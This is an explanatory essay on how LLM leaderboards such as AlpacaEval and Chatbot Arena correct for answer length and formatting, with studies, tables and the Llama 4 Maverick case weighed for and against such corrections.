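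The separate coefficient follows each model's own record more closely, but it isn't necessarily fairer. Voters may reward the first model's long answers because the extra words contain working code or a step that a shorter explanation would leave out. In that case, the separate coefficient would deduct the most points from the model whose extra length was most useful. The shared coefficient would deduct fewer points from that model but too many from the second, whose extra words had gained it little.

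Because all models share the same style coefficients, every vote helps to estimate them. AlpacaEval has only 805 verdicts for estimating how length affects a given model's results. On the Arena, a newly added model with few votes gets a correction based on data from all the others. Unlike AlpacaEval's method, style control does not need each model's answers to vary in length, because it assumes that length affects every model's results in the same way.

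A shared coefficient is also harder for a single developer to manipulate. AlpacaEval's penalty guards against developers shortening a model's bad answers. In the Arena, this trick would barely move the coefficient, because one model's votes make up a small part of the data. The short answers would still receive only the standard allowance for their length.

Unlike in AlpacaEval, adding a model can change every other model's correction. If many new models write long answers that voters dislike, the shared length coefficient falls, so the wordy models already on the leaderboard lose fewer points to the correction.

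### Style control on Arena today

Style control began as an option alongside the raw ranking, and in early 2025 the leaderboard still had a column for each. In a copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, OpenAI's o1-preview ranks 10th by raw score and 8th under style control. In May 2025, LMArena, the company the project had become, listed style control among the site's features but did not call it the default.

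Style control was apparently the default by late August 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records on 26 August 2025 that the leaderboard for models with web search would default to "ordinary Bradley-Terry". That note would make little sense unless other leaderboards defaulted to style control, and no later entry reverses this. The switch therefore probably happened between early 2025 and that August.

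Arena made the exception because style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, and it wanted to study those effects first. Such differences limit how well shared coefficients work in practice. Lee and colleagues had already found that correcting for length mattered much more for summaries than for dialogue. Arena's overall text ranking nevertheless applies one length coefficient to all requests, including those for code, poems and medical explanations.

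Style control covers only some of the site's leaderboards. When Arena released its leaderboard history as a public dataset in 2026, four of the ten leaderboards had both a raw and a style-controlled version:

| Leaderboard | Style-controlled version |
|---|---|
| Text | Yes |
| Vision (questions about images) | Yes |
| Search | Yes |
| Document (questions about uploaded files) | Yes |
| Web development | No |
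| Image generation and editing (two leaderboards) | No |
| Video generation and editing (three leaderboards) | No |

In the last three rows, voters compare websites, pictures or videos, so a count of headers or bullet points would mean little. The Search leaderboard has a style-controlled version, although the last default Arena announced for it was the raw ranking.

The method has changed little. Arena uses Bradley-Terry partly because it is easy to extend with additional features, such as style control, according to its *FAQ*. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, is the 2024 post at a new address, with the same four features. In April 2025, the operators also tried sentiment control, a version that added emoji and tone.

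LMArena has since released Arena-Rank, the open-source package that calculates its leaderboards. It implements style control as an extension that accepts extra information about each contest. Since July 2025, the calculation has also given less weight to contests that appear often in the data, so that models with many votes don't dominate the result. This increased the uncertainty in the scores and produced more ties, so changes in rank in 2026 are hard to compare with those in 2024.

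The August 2024 coefficients are also out of date. They come from contests between models that have since left the top of the ranking, and both the answers and the voters have changed. The length coefficient of 0.249 is evidence of how people voted that summer. Arena re-estimates the coefficients as votes accumulate, so its current scores don't depend on that figure.

In May 2026, Arena used the same technique to correct for two biases unrelated to style. It had been turning 10% of single-model chat sessions into contests between two randomly chosen models. In these contests, voters favoured the answer on the left. Models also did better if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a feature for each bias to the regressions for text, vision, search and documents, the four leaderboards that have style control.

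These two corrections are much easier to justify than style control. Models don't control which side of the screen they appear on or who wrote the earlier messages, but they do produce the length and formatting of their answers. Arena could therefore remove the influence of screen side and earlier authorship without deciding what makes an answer good.

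## The view that length and formatting distort scores

Dubois and colleagues treat length as an unwanted influence on the judge, separate from answer quality. Anyone who accepts this will want to remove that influence, just as Arena removed the advantage of answers shown on the left side of the screen. In its 2024 post, LMSYS cited studies suggesting that people are biased towards "pretty" and more detailed answers.

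### The verbosity-prompt test

Dubois and colleagues call an evaluation length gameable if just telling a model to be more or less verbose significantly changes its score. They want this gameability to be low because an evaluation should prioritize an answer's content over its style. They also think scores shouldn't depend much on the prompt, since few leaderboard readers think of it as part of what is being ranked.

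The gameability test ran each of six models, including the baseline, through AlpacaEval three times, once with no extra instruction, once with a request for brevity and once with a request for detail.

| Model | Raw: verbose | Raw: standard | Raw: concise | Adjusted: verbose | Adjusted: standard | Adjusted: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
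| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 23.2 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.8 | 9.2 | 7.4 | 22.0 | 19.3 | 15.8 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 4.5 |

The baseline model's raw scores span 41 points, but its adjusted scores span less than 10. To summarize all six models, Dubois and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each model's three scores relative to their average. Length control reduced this relative standard deviation from 25% to 10%.

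The raw ranking changes most easily when one developer asks for long answers and the others don't. Claude 2.1 ranked fourth of the six models with no extra instruction, but its verbose score of 24.4% would have put it second. The concise GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9%, below the verbose versions of three models that it easily outscored when all had the same instruction. After length control, even the concise GPT-4 Turbo outscored every version of every other model.

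Length control worked less well in the middle of the table. Claude 2.1's adjusted scores span 12 points, compared with 15 for its raw scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo's range grew slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.2, but its scores also rose, so the range is smaller relative to them. Mixtral would rank second on adjusted scores if every model were told to be concise, and fourth if every model were told to be verbose. Dubois and colleagues describe the adjusted rankings as generally stable, but first place is more stable than the next three.

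Even if some of the verbose answers were better, the second reason still applies. All six models can write longer answers when asked, and a user who wants more detail can add the same sentence to a prompt. A model's default length is therefore closer to a setting than to an ability, and a ranking of abilities shouldn't reward developers for choosing a particular setting.

### Why length stops signalling quality

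Length can start out as a reasonable clue to quality, because a model that knows more about a subject has more to say about it. But it is much easier to make a model's answers longer than to make the model more knowledgeable. Dubois and colleagues point out that a feature like length may predict people's preferences at first, then predict them less well once model builders optimise for it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* makes the same point about leaderboards in general, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

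Formatting is just as easy to add. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on pairs of answers with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write like the preferred answer in each pair and less like the other. The preferred answers had three bold section headings and the others had two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per answer before training to 81.1 afterwards, and in some answers it made nearly every word a heading.

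When Geng and colleagues reversed the preference, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings it stayed at about 6. The model had learned the direction of the preference and carried it far beyond anything in the training answers. The experiment is an extreme case because only the number of headings decided which answer counted as better. Real judges also care about other things, and few would choose an answer made almost entirely of headings. Still, a slight but consistent preference for formatting can have a large effect once developers train on it.

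Checking an answer takes more effort than seeing how long it is. A voter who asks about a medicine's side effects would have to look up each claim to know which of two answers is more accurate, but can see at a glance which looks more thorough. Voters who are in a hurry or don't know the subject may judge by apparent thoroughness instead of checking.

Some evidence suggests that people check answers less than they should. In F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain, 35.5% of users said they rarely or never check answers that sound confident. F-Secure sells security software, so it has an interest in such findings. The question was also about confidence, not length.

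In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants spent an average of 80.7 seconds reviewing a chatbot's response before evaluating it. Those who had first answered clarifying questions from the chatbot spent 55.0 seconds, and they also spent less time when the response contained an error. So something other than correctness can affect how closely people examine a response. The study didn't test whether length also has this effect, which would require experiments that give judges flawed or padded answers.

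This argument applies better to Arena's voters than to AlpacaEval's judge. The judge is a language model that processes both answers in full, so it can't skim as a hurried person might. If it prefers longer answers, the preference must have another source, such as the human choices used in its training.

### What long answers cost readers

Longer answers also take more time to read. In the example about boiling an egg, both answers give the same cooking times, but the second is nine times as long. A reader who wants only the cooking times has to find them in the longer answer and gains nothing from the rest. The raw win rate reflects this extra effort only if the judge takes it into account.

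Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured how much models write when a short answer is enough. Some of their 304 prompts asked for a single fact, such as the capital of Australia, and some for one line of code. Others were too vague to answer, such as the single word "help", so the best reply was a short question. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient, then counted how many more characters each model used.

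The typical excess differed about tenfold across 76 models. Every model got the same prompts, so differences this large must come from the models themselves. Borisov and colleagues point out that the extra text also costs money and uses energy, because the cost of running a model rises roughly in line with the number of tokens it writes. But they chose prompts that need little text, so their results don't show how much of a long answer to a difficult question is unnecessary.

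*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) compared models' answers with the reference answers in existing question sets. Models from the GPT-4, Gemma 2 and Mistral families mostly wrote three to ten times as much as the reference, and those from the Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 families often wrote more than ten times as much. These ratios can exaggerate the burden on readers, because in some sets the reference answers averaged under ten tokens, and a reply ten times that length is a short paragraph.

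Longer replies don't reliably come with better work, either. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared several conversations in which the same model worked through the same task with a simulated user. Models mostly performed better when their replies were shorter. The researchers concluded that long replies were bad for the models as well as for users, who have to read them. The comparison rules out differences between models and between tasks as explanations, but not the possibility that a model writes more because it has already gone wrong.

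These studies measure how much models write, but none asked people whether they minded. Product changes are more direct evidence. In May 2026, OpenAI made GPT‑5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) promised less of "the verbosity and overformatting that can make responses too long". ForkLog (2026) reproduced a company post that described the model as more concise, "which we heard you wanted". eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT’s New Default Model* reports that the model used about 30% fewer words and 29% fewer lines. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* reports that a further update promised "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses".

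OpenAI didn't say how many users had complained, and it has a financial reason to prefer shorter answers. But cutting answers by almost a third would be risky for a company with hundreds of millions of users if most of those users liked the old length. Esposito (2025), in *AI Should Be More Human, Not More Complex*, claims that users of AI search overwhelmingly prefer concise answers with sources, but the study deserves little weight because its author runs a software company and gives even the number of participants, 10,000, as an estimate.

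Arena's voters seem to prefer longer answers. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues repeated the style-control regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adding emoji and tone. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The next largest, for negative tone, was −0.043.

A supporter of adjustment can explain the difference by how each group uses the answers. An Arena voter compares two answers once and often has no further use for either, while someone who relies on a chatbot every day has to read all of its answers and will notice if they are too long. This explanation is plausible, but the two groups also contain different people who ask different things, and the models changed between 2025 and 2026.

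If readers' time matters, removing the effect of length is a modest response, because neither a raw nor a length-controlled win rate deducts anything for that time. Someone who cared mainly about reading time would want a score that falls when a model writes more than it needs to, as Borisov and colleagues' measure does.

### Llama 4 Maverick on Arena

Developers who want a high raw score have a reason to train models to write in the style judges prefer. In April 2025, Meta entered a model on Arena that it had tuned this way. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a statement in which LMArena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer.

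The model was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released for public download that month. Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quoted, cited the experimental version's Arena score of 1417. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The downloadable version was more concise and lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies.

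The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) gives three ranks for the two versions:

| Version of Llama 4 Maverick | Arena ranking | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Without style control | 2 |
| Experimental | With style control | 5 |
| Public | As of 12 April | 32 |

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests so people could judge for themselves. The model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its opponents', with frequent emoticons. The Decoder took this as a sign that Meta had tuned the model for the benchmark. Meta told reporters that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena didn't expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental.

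*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes how a company can tune for Arena without deciding on a style in advance. Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the highest-scoring one. The paper reports finding 27 Meta models in private testing in a single month before the release of Llama 4. If voters lean towards longer answers, this selection will tend to favour a wordy version, even if nobody at the company intended that. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, so they have a stake in these rules.

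The case shows that the incentive is real, but it is weaker evidence that style control fixes the problem. The correction moved the experimental model down only three places, and the public version ranked another 27 places below that. Some of that gap may come from features that style control leaves out. In the regression with emoji and tone, emoji made almost no difference, but a very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029, about the same as that for headers. The experimental version may also have been better at conversation in ways that voters were right to reward.

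Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the public version 15th of 101 models at its release, based on an index built from other benchmarks. This doesn't show which Arena rank was more accurate, because the index covers a different set of models and gives weight to abilities, such as mathematics, that matter less in ordinary chat.

### Incentives created by the adjusted score

Critics can reply that developers will optimise for any score that gets attention, including an adjusted one. If length control gives extra credit to short answers, developers may cut useful material to get it.

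Dubois and colleagues tried a crude version of this. They took a set of GPT-4's answers, left unchanged those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The raw win rate was only 3.7%. Length control raised it to 25.9% without any safeguard, and to 12.2% with regularisation, the weak penalty on large length coefficients.

Regularisation therefore removed about three-fifths of the inflation, leaving 8.5 points. On the same test, the length-normalised win rate rose by 3.6 points and the length-balanced one by 40.8. Dubois and colleagues report that regularisation had no noticeable effect on models whose developers weren't trying to exploit the correction.

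A developer would gain from this cheating only if 12.2% were higher than the complete answers' score after length control. Every version of GPT-4 that Dubois and colleagues list from the March 2024 leaderboard had an adjusted score of at least 30.2%, so cutting the answers would have lowered the score even without regularisation. The test doesn't cover subtler schemes that might work better, such as trimming weak answers by a third instead of destroying them.

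Geng and colleagues describe what may be an accidental penalty. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on the same pairs of answers. For one copy, the preferred answer was always the one from the larger of two small models, while for the other, GPT-4o chose the preferred answer. The copies had similar averages across 11 benchmarks, 63.4 and 62.9, but the one trained on GPT-4o's choices did worse on AlpacaEval.

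Its answers to AlpacaEval's prompts were about 200 characters longer, and Geng and colleagues think the length correction is the likely reason for its low score. They suspect that GPT-4o tended to choose the longer answer, so the model learned to write more, and AlpacaEval then penalised the extra length.

Defenders of length control can answer that it subtracts only the advantage that the regression attributes to length. If that estimate is right, the wordier copy finished behind only because the judge would have preferred its answers less often at equal length. In that case the correction worked as intended, since training on GPT-4o's choices had led the model to add words that didn't improve its answers. If the regression instead attributed the benefit of useful content to length, the correction lowered the copy's score too much. The two copies' raw win rates would help to show whether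 the correction mattered at all. If the wordier copy was also behind before the adjustment, length control can't be the whole explanation.

The verbosity test gives defenders a broader reply. Telling the six models to be concise raised none of their scores, even after length control, so the results gave developers no reason to make their models terse. Asking for more detail raised the adjusted scores of five models, though usually by less than it raised their raw scores. GPT-4 Turbo gained 1.6 points on the adjusted score and 14.3 on the raw one, while Claude 2.1 gained 5.0 and 8.7.

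## The view that length and formatting can make an answer better

Some of the extra detail that models added in the verbosity test was probably useful. If judges often pick longer answers because those answers contain more of what the reader needs, then correcting for length also removes some of the credit for being helpful.

Suppose someone asks how to replace a light switch. One model answers in 50 tokens, with instructions to unscrew the old switch, move its wires to the new one and screw that into place. Another answers in 150 tokens. The extra length could prevent an electric shock, because the instructions start with turning off the power at the breaker and checking with a tester that the wires are dead. The longer answer also includes a suggestion to photograph the wiring before disconnecting anything.

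Suppose someone asks what a 15% tip on $80 comes to. One model gives the tip ($12) and the total ($92) in 20 tokens. Another takes 60 tokens, 40 of them padding that repeats the question, explains what a percentage is and offers help with other sums.

Style control treats both cases the same. Each longer answer is three times as long as its rival, so each gets a length fraction of 0.5, and a win is attributed to length to the same degree in both cases. AlpacaEval's length term does worse here because it depends on the absolute difference in length. For any one model whose wins rise with length, it attributes more of the light-switch win than of the tip win to length, although the extra length improved only the light-switch answer.

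### What incomplete answers leave out

The clearest evidence that leaving things out can matter more than getting things wrong comes from medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on real questions from general physicians to specialists, plus 1,000 variants. Specialists had rated which actions an answer should and should not recommend. Following the models' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Results were similar on *IatroBench* (2026), a smaller benchmark. Its six models had average scores from 0.79 to 2.28 for harm by omission, while four of the six scored below 0.5 for harm from what they did say.

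But a long answer can also be incomplete, as when a page of advice omits the one test that matters. When Wu and colleagues prompted models to give complete answers in either 200 or 500 words, general-purpose models improved but specialised clinical tools got worse. Their grading was also strict, so an action often counted as missing if the answer only implied it.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether long answers had an unfair advantage. They penalised answers longer than the longest reference answer derived from the experts' ratings, and the ranking of models barely changed (a rank correlation above 0.99). The benchmark gives credit for specific actions, so padding does not raise the score. A judge comparing two answers without a checklist of those actions has to notice that the light-switch answer never mentions the breaker. Someone who has to ask how to replace a switch may well miss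 this, and a general preference for fuller answers would then sometimes lead to the right choice.

### Headings and lists for readers who scan

The argument for formatting is that people look for what they need instead of reading every word. In *How Users Read on the Web*, the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen (1997) reported that 79% of the website users he and his colleague John Morkes tested always scanned a new page, and only 16% read word by word. He recommended highlighted keywords, meaningful sub-headings and bulleted lists, which are nearly the same as the bold text, headers and lists that style control adjusts for.

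The same research does not support longer text. Nielsen and Morkes's 1997 study, *Concise, SCANNABLE, and Objective*, compared five versions of a website. Making the text easy to scan raised measured usability by 47%, while making it concise raised it by 58%. *Follow web standards*, a page of US government writing advice, adds that people read a smaller share of a page as the word count rises. An argument for formatting is therefore not automatically an argument for longer answers, even though the two often occur together.

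These were websites, not chatbot answers, and a person who has just asked a question may read the reply more closely than a page found while browsing. Formatting also helps more with some requests than with others. Numbered steps help someone working on a switch keep their place as they look back and forth at their phone, but bold headings add almost nothing to an answer that gives two cooking times for an egg. Style control counts formatting the same way whether or not it helps the reader. Any resulting unfairness is usually small, because the published coefficients for formatting were low.

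### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to find out what a model judge is rewarding when it picks the longer answer. They assume that quality has two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that a judge will accept an answer. It depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, and Hu and colleagues define it as independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it tends to grow with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about one thing once another is known. Here the instruction is known, so the measure should reflect how much the answer adds to it.

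They calculated it with a formula by the mathematician John von Neumann, which earlier researchers had applied to language models. The formula takes a matrix whose eigenvalues λ add up to one and returns −Σ λ log λ. The result is high when the weight is spread over many independent directions and low when a few dominate. Repeating a text adds no new directions, so by this measure a text copied three times holds no more information than the original.

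The experiments used AlpacaEval's usual instructions, baseline and judge. To vary desirability, Hu and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to write answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or "verbose", which here meant full of trivia and unrelated anecdotes. In other prompts, they asked for especially relevant or logical answers. They kept the information mass as close as they could to that of ordinary answers. The prompts for undesirable answers all brought the win rate well below 50%, and the prompts for relevant or logical answers raised it.

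They also took ordinary answers and pasted each one three times. These copied answers won less than half the time against the originals, so length alone doesn't raise the win rate with this judge, at least when the extra text is obviously useless. The "verbose" answers also lost, which suggests that rambling doesn't help either. Repetition has more effect on weaker judges. The copied answers had a much higher win rate when the small model Llama 3 8B was the judge, whereas the larger Llama 3 70B gave results similar to GPT-4 Turbo's.

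To vary information mass, Hu and colleagues asked for concise or detailed answers. Detailed answers had the highest entropy and won most often, and concise ones had the lowest and won least. This comparison can't show that information was the cause, because length rose along with it. In another test they asked GPT-4 Turbo to keep within set word limits and compared the results with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words:

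| Words requested | Average words | Entropy per answer | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The raw win rate fell in the last row although the entropy kept rising. Hu and colleagues explain that very long answers can be less desirable, for instance because they are less consistent. That is plausible, but it conflicts with their definition, which treats desirability as independent of length. If long answers tend to be less consistent, quality doesn't divide as neatly as the formula implies.

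Hu and colleagues used these results to write a "Quality Enhancement" prompt, which asks for detail, relevance and logic. It raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50.0% to 70.2%. Averaged across six sets of instructions, it raised the win rates of four models by 16 to 23 points each. Hu and colleagues took these gains as a sign that the answers had improved, although Dubois and colleagues had taken a similar rise, after their own request for detail, as a sign that the benchmark was easy to game. Both readings fit the judge's verdicts, so choosing between them requires knowing what people thought of the answers.

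### How people voted on the same answers

Hu and colleagues asked people to compare concise, detailed and quality-enhanced answers with AlpacaEval's usual baseline answers, and compared the results with the judge's two scores.

| Answers | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
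| GPT-4 Turbo, quality-enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 11.1% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1% | 50.8% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, quality-enhanced | 53.5% | 56.5% | 42.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2% | 13.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5% | 42.7% | 38.5% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, quality-enhanced | 46.6% | 48.9% | 40.6% |

On average, the raw win rate differs from the human one by 3.9 points, and the length-controlled rate differs by 13.6. The prompts also affected people's preferences about as much as the judge's. Between GPT-4 Turbo's concise and quality-enhanced answers, the human win rate rose by 56 points and the judge's by 54, so a two-sentence request for detail worked on both. That is a problem for length control, because Dubois and colleagues justified it partly by supposing that builders could win over the judge in ways that wouldn't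 work on people.

The raters were 25 researchers and professionals from the technology industry with expertise in language models. Hu and colleagues divided each set of 805 answers into eight parts of about 100 and gave each part to five randomly chosen raters, with the two answers in random positions. That is enough data to rule out chance as the cause of a gap of 24 points. But Hu and colleagues don't report how often the raters agreed, or how they combined five votes into one verdict. Majority voting would exaggerate a preference, because if each rater independently favours an answer with 60% probability, a majority of five will favour it 68% of the time. Language-model experts may also have more patience for detail than most people.

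The concise prompt is a bigger problem because it told the models to "limit details to the most crucial points only", which removed content as well as words. Dubois and colleagues also asked the same model to be brief, but told it to keep all the necessary information. Those answers scored about 7 points higher than Hu and colleagues' concise ones, both before and after adjustment. The 10.8% therefore partly measures how much people miss what a terse answer omits. That fits the argument from completeness well, but it doesn't show that people dislike brevity when nothing is missing.

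Defenders of length control can also say that the adjusted score was never meant to predict raw votes. If people also favour longer answers, a score that corrects for length has to differ from their votes. This is a fair answer to Hu and colleagues, who treat every such difference as a fault in the metric. It is harder to reconcile with the argument that length control must be right because it brings AlpacaEval closer to Chatbot Arena, which also uses raw human votes. Anyone making both arguments has to explain why agreement with votes counts in one case and not in the other. Perhaps it is because the Arena comparison covers many models writing at their normal lengths, while Hu and colleagues pushed three models to extremes.

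### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues' alternative, AdapAlpaca, changes the reference answer instead of correcting the score. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five reference answers to every instruction, one in each of the word ranges in the table above. AdapAlpaca compares a 150-word answer with the reference of up to 200 words, and a 700-word answer with the one of 600 to 800. The judge always compares two real answers of roughly similar length, so nobody has to estimate how it would have judged answers that were never written.

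People also compared the answers with these references. Their votes allow a fairer test of length control, which is meant to estimate the results of such comparisons.

| Answers | People, similar length | Judge, similar length | Length-controlled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 29.6% | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 56.0% | 55.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, quality-enhanced | 58.9% | 57.8% | 49.4% |
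| Llama 3 70B, concise | 7.2% | 6.1% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 42.0% | 43.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, quality-enhanced | 51.6% | 50.9% | 42.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 8.6% | 7.4% | 31.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 40.0% | 38.9% | 38.5% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, quality-enhanced | 43.2% | 44.0% | 40.6% |

For the detailed answers, the length-controlled win rate is within 3.4 points of the win rate from human votes between answers of similar length. For all three sets of quality-enhanced answers, it is too low by that measure, by as much as 9.5 points. People still preferred GPT-4 Turbo's quality-enhanced answers when the opposing answer was about as long, but the length-controlled win rate of 49.4% puts them level with the baseline.

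The largest errors are in the concise answers from Llama and Qwen. Length control gives them win rates of 26% and 31%, while people gave them 7% and 9%. They did hardly any better against a shorter opponent, so brevity was probably not the main reason they had lost to the usual baseline. The regression seems to have attributed weaknesses to length that had other causes. This may be because most of these answers were presumably much shorter than the baseline's, which left few cases near equal length to fit the regression on.

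This is less conclusive because the word ranges are wide. A 40-word answer can still be compared with a 180-word reference, so some of the 7% may come from a remaining difference in length. Another reason for caution is that the judge's win rates are within 1.2 points of the human ones in all nine rows, which is remarkably close for 805 comparisons per row. A replication by another team would be valuable.

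Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to test three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model, before and after direct preference optimisation, which had made its answers roughly 40% longer. When the opposing answers were about as long, the gain from training shrank from 4.7 to 3.2 points for the smallest model and from 8.3 to 7.0 for the largest, so most of the improvement remained.

AdapAlpaca still depends on a decision about whether length should count, and the decision is the same as in length control, only made earlier. A model that explains the light switch in 40 words and leaves out the breaker is compared with a reference that also had to be short and may have left out the breaker too. A model that writes 900 words about a tip is compared with another 900-word answer. Neither model is penalized for misjudging how much to write. This is hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' own theory,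 in which information mass is half of quality. They want a judge to value information, but they also call length an extraneous factor, and their benchmark holds most of the differences in information constant.

### When extra information misleads

Information mass can also rise because an answer contains more false or irrelevant statements. Hu and colleagues' desirability is meant to reflect those flaws, but it can do so only if the judge detects them.

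*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested how well these models judge answers to questions about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, accuracy dropped to slightly above guessing. The judges had been relying on informativeness as a sign of correctness, which worked only when the more informative answer was usually right.

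Voters apparently take a similar shortcut with citations, rewarding irrelevant ones almost as much as those that support the claim. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on models that search the web and, in a sample of some 800 conversations, checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. In the regression on votes, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones had 0.273.

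It is unclear whether longer answers are generally less accurate. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) cites studies that found more factual errors later in a text, and another that found no more made-up content in longer descriptions. The completeness argument requires only some of the extra material to be correct and relevant, but a judge who can't check the material can't tell which parts are.

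### Length that depends on the request

Part of the disagreement comes from assuming that length has the same value in every answer. The right length for the light-switch answer is wrong for the tip. Sometimes the user specifies the length. If someone asks for a 500-word essay and gets 200 words, the model has failed, and a correction that excuses the short essay is a mistake. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents a method for removing length effects, mentions such requests among its limitations and leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length.

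Voters on the Arena's search section seem to make this distinction. Miroyan and colleagues found a length coefficient of 0.334 across all requests but only 0.156 for simple factual lookups. These figures are correlations, and voters still leaned towards longer answers on the lookups. But if voters preferred longer answers only out of reflex, the preference probably wouldn't fall by half when they wanted a single fact.

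Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, built this idea into a reward model. Theirs gives each answer one score for quality and another for length, and a third component reads only the prompt to decide how much the length score should count:

total score = quality + weight(prompt) × length

They compared it with an ordinary reward model and two earlier methods, one that balances the training data by length and another, Odin, that separates out a length score and discards it. They measured how often each disagreed with people's choices between two answers to the same question.

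| Reward model | Errors where people chose the shorter answer | Errors where people chose the longer answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64% | 19% | 62.2% |
| Balanced data | 37% | 44% | 59.1% |
| Odin | 39% | 45% | 57.9% |
| Adapted to the prompt | 47% | 30% | 63.2% |

Removing the effect of length for every prompt corrected many errors that favoured long answers but introduced more errors that favoured short ones, so overall accuracy fell. The adaptive version avoided that loss. Its lead over the ordinary model is less certain, because the ordinary model was slightly more accurate when Bu and colleagues repeated the test with two other base models. They also call a question "length-sensitive" whenever people chose the longer answer to it, which doesn't show that the question needed a longer answer.

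The language models trained with these reward models give some further support. GPT-4o judged the answers of the model trained with the adaptive version better in 37% of comparisons and those of the model trained with the ordinary version better in 28%, with the rest tied. The answers of the model trained with the adaptive version were about 13% shorter, so any bias toward length in GPT-4o would have worked against this result.

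Other training experiments also suggest that a uniform correction can make answers worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised a small Llama model for every token it wrote. Its answers got shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly, while its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. A leaderboard doesn't train models, so length control could have this effect only indirectly, if developers shortened their models' answers to suit the adjusted score.

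*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some recent reward models have gone from rewarding verbosity to penalising it. The paper aims for something narrower than neutrality about length: two correct answers to a school maths problem should score the same regardless of length, and a wrong answer should never score higher than a right one because it is wordier. This standard is easy to defend, but it applies only to questions with checkable answers, and many requests to a chatbot have none.

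For more open requests, *ACE-RL* (2025) uses a language model to predict an acceptable range of lengths for each instruction. An answer shorter than the range is probably incomplete, and a longer one is probably padded. An evaluation could do the same and adjust only the scores of answers outside the range, much as Wu and colleagues penalised only the text beyond their longest reference answer. But ACE-RL is designed for long-form writing, and its limits are multiples of 100 words. That may be precise enough for an essay, but it would not separate the plain answer about the tip from the padded one, because both are under 100 words.

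## The view that raw and adjusted scores answer different questions

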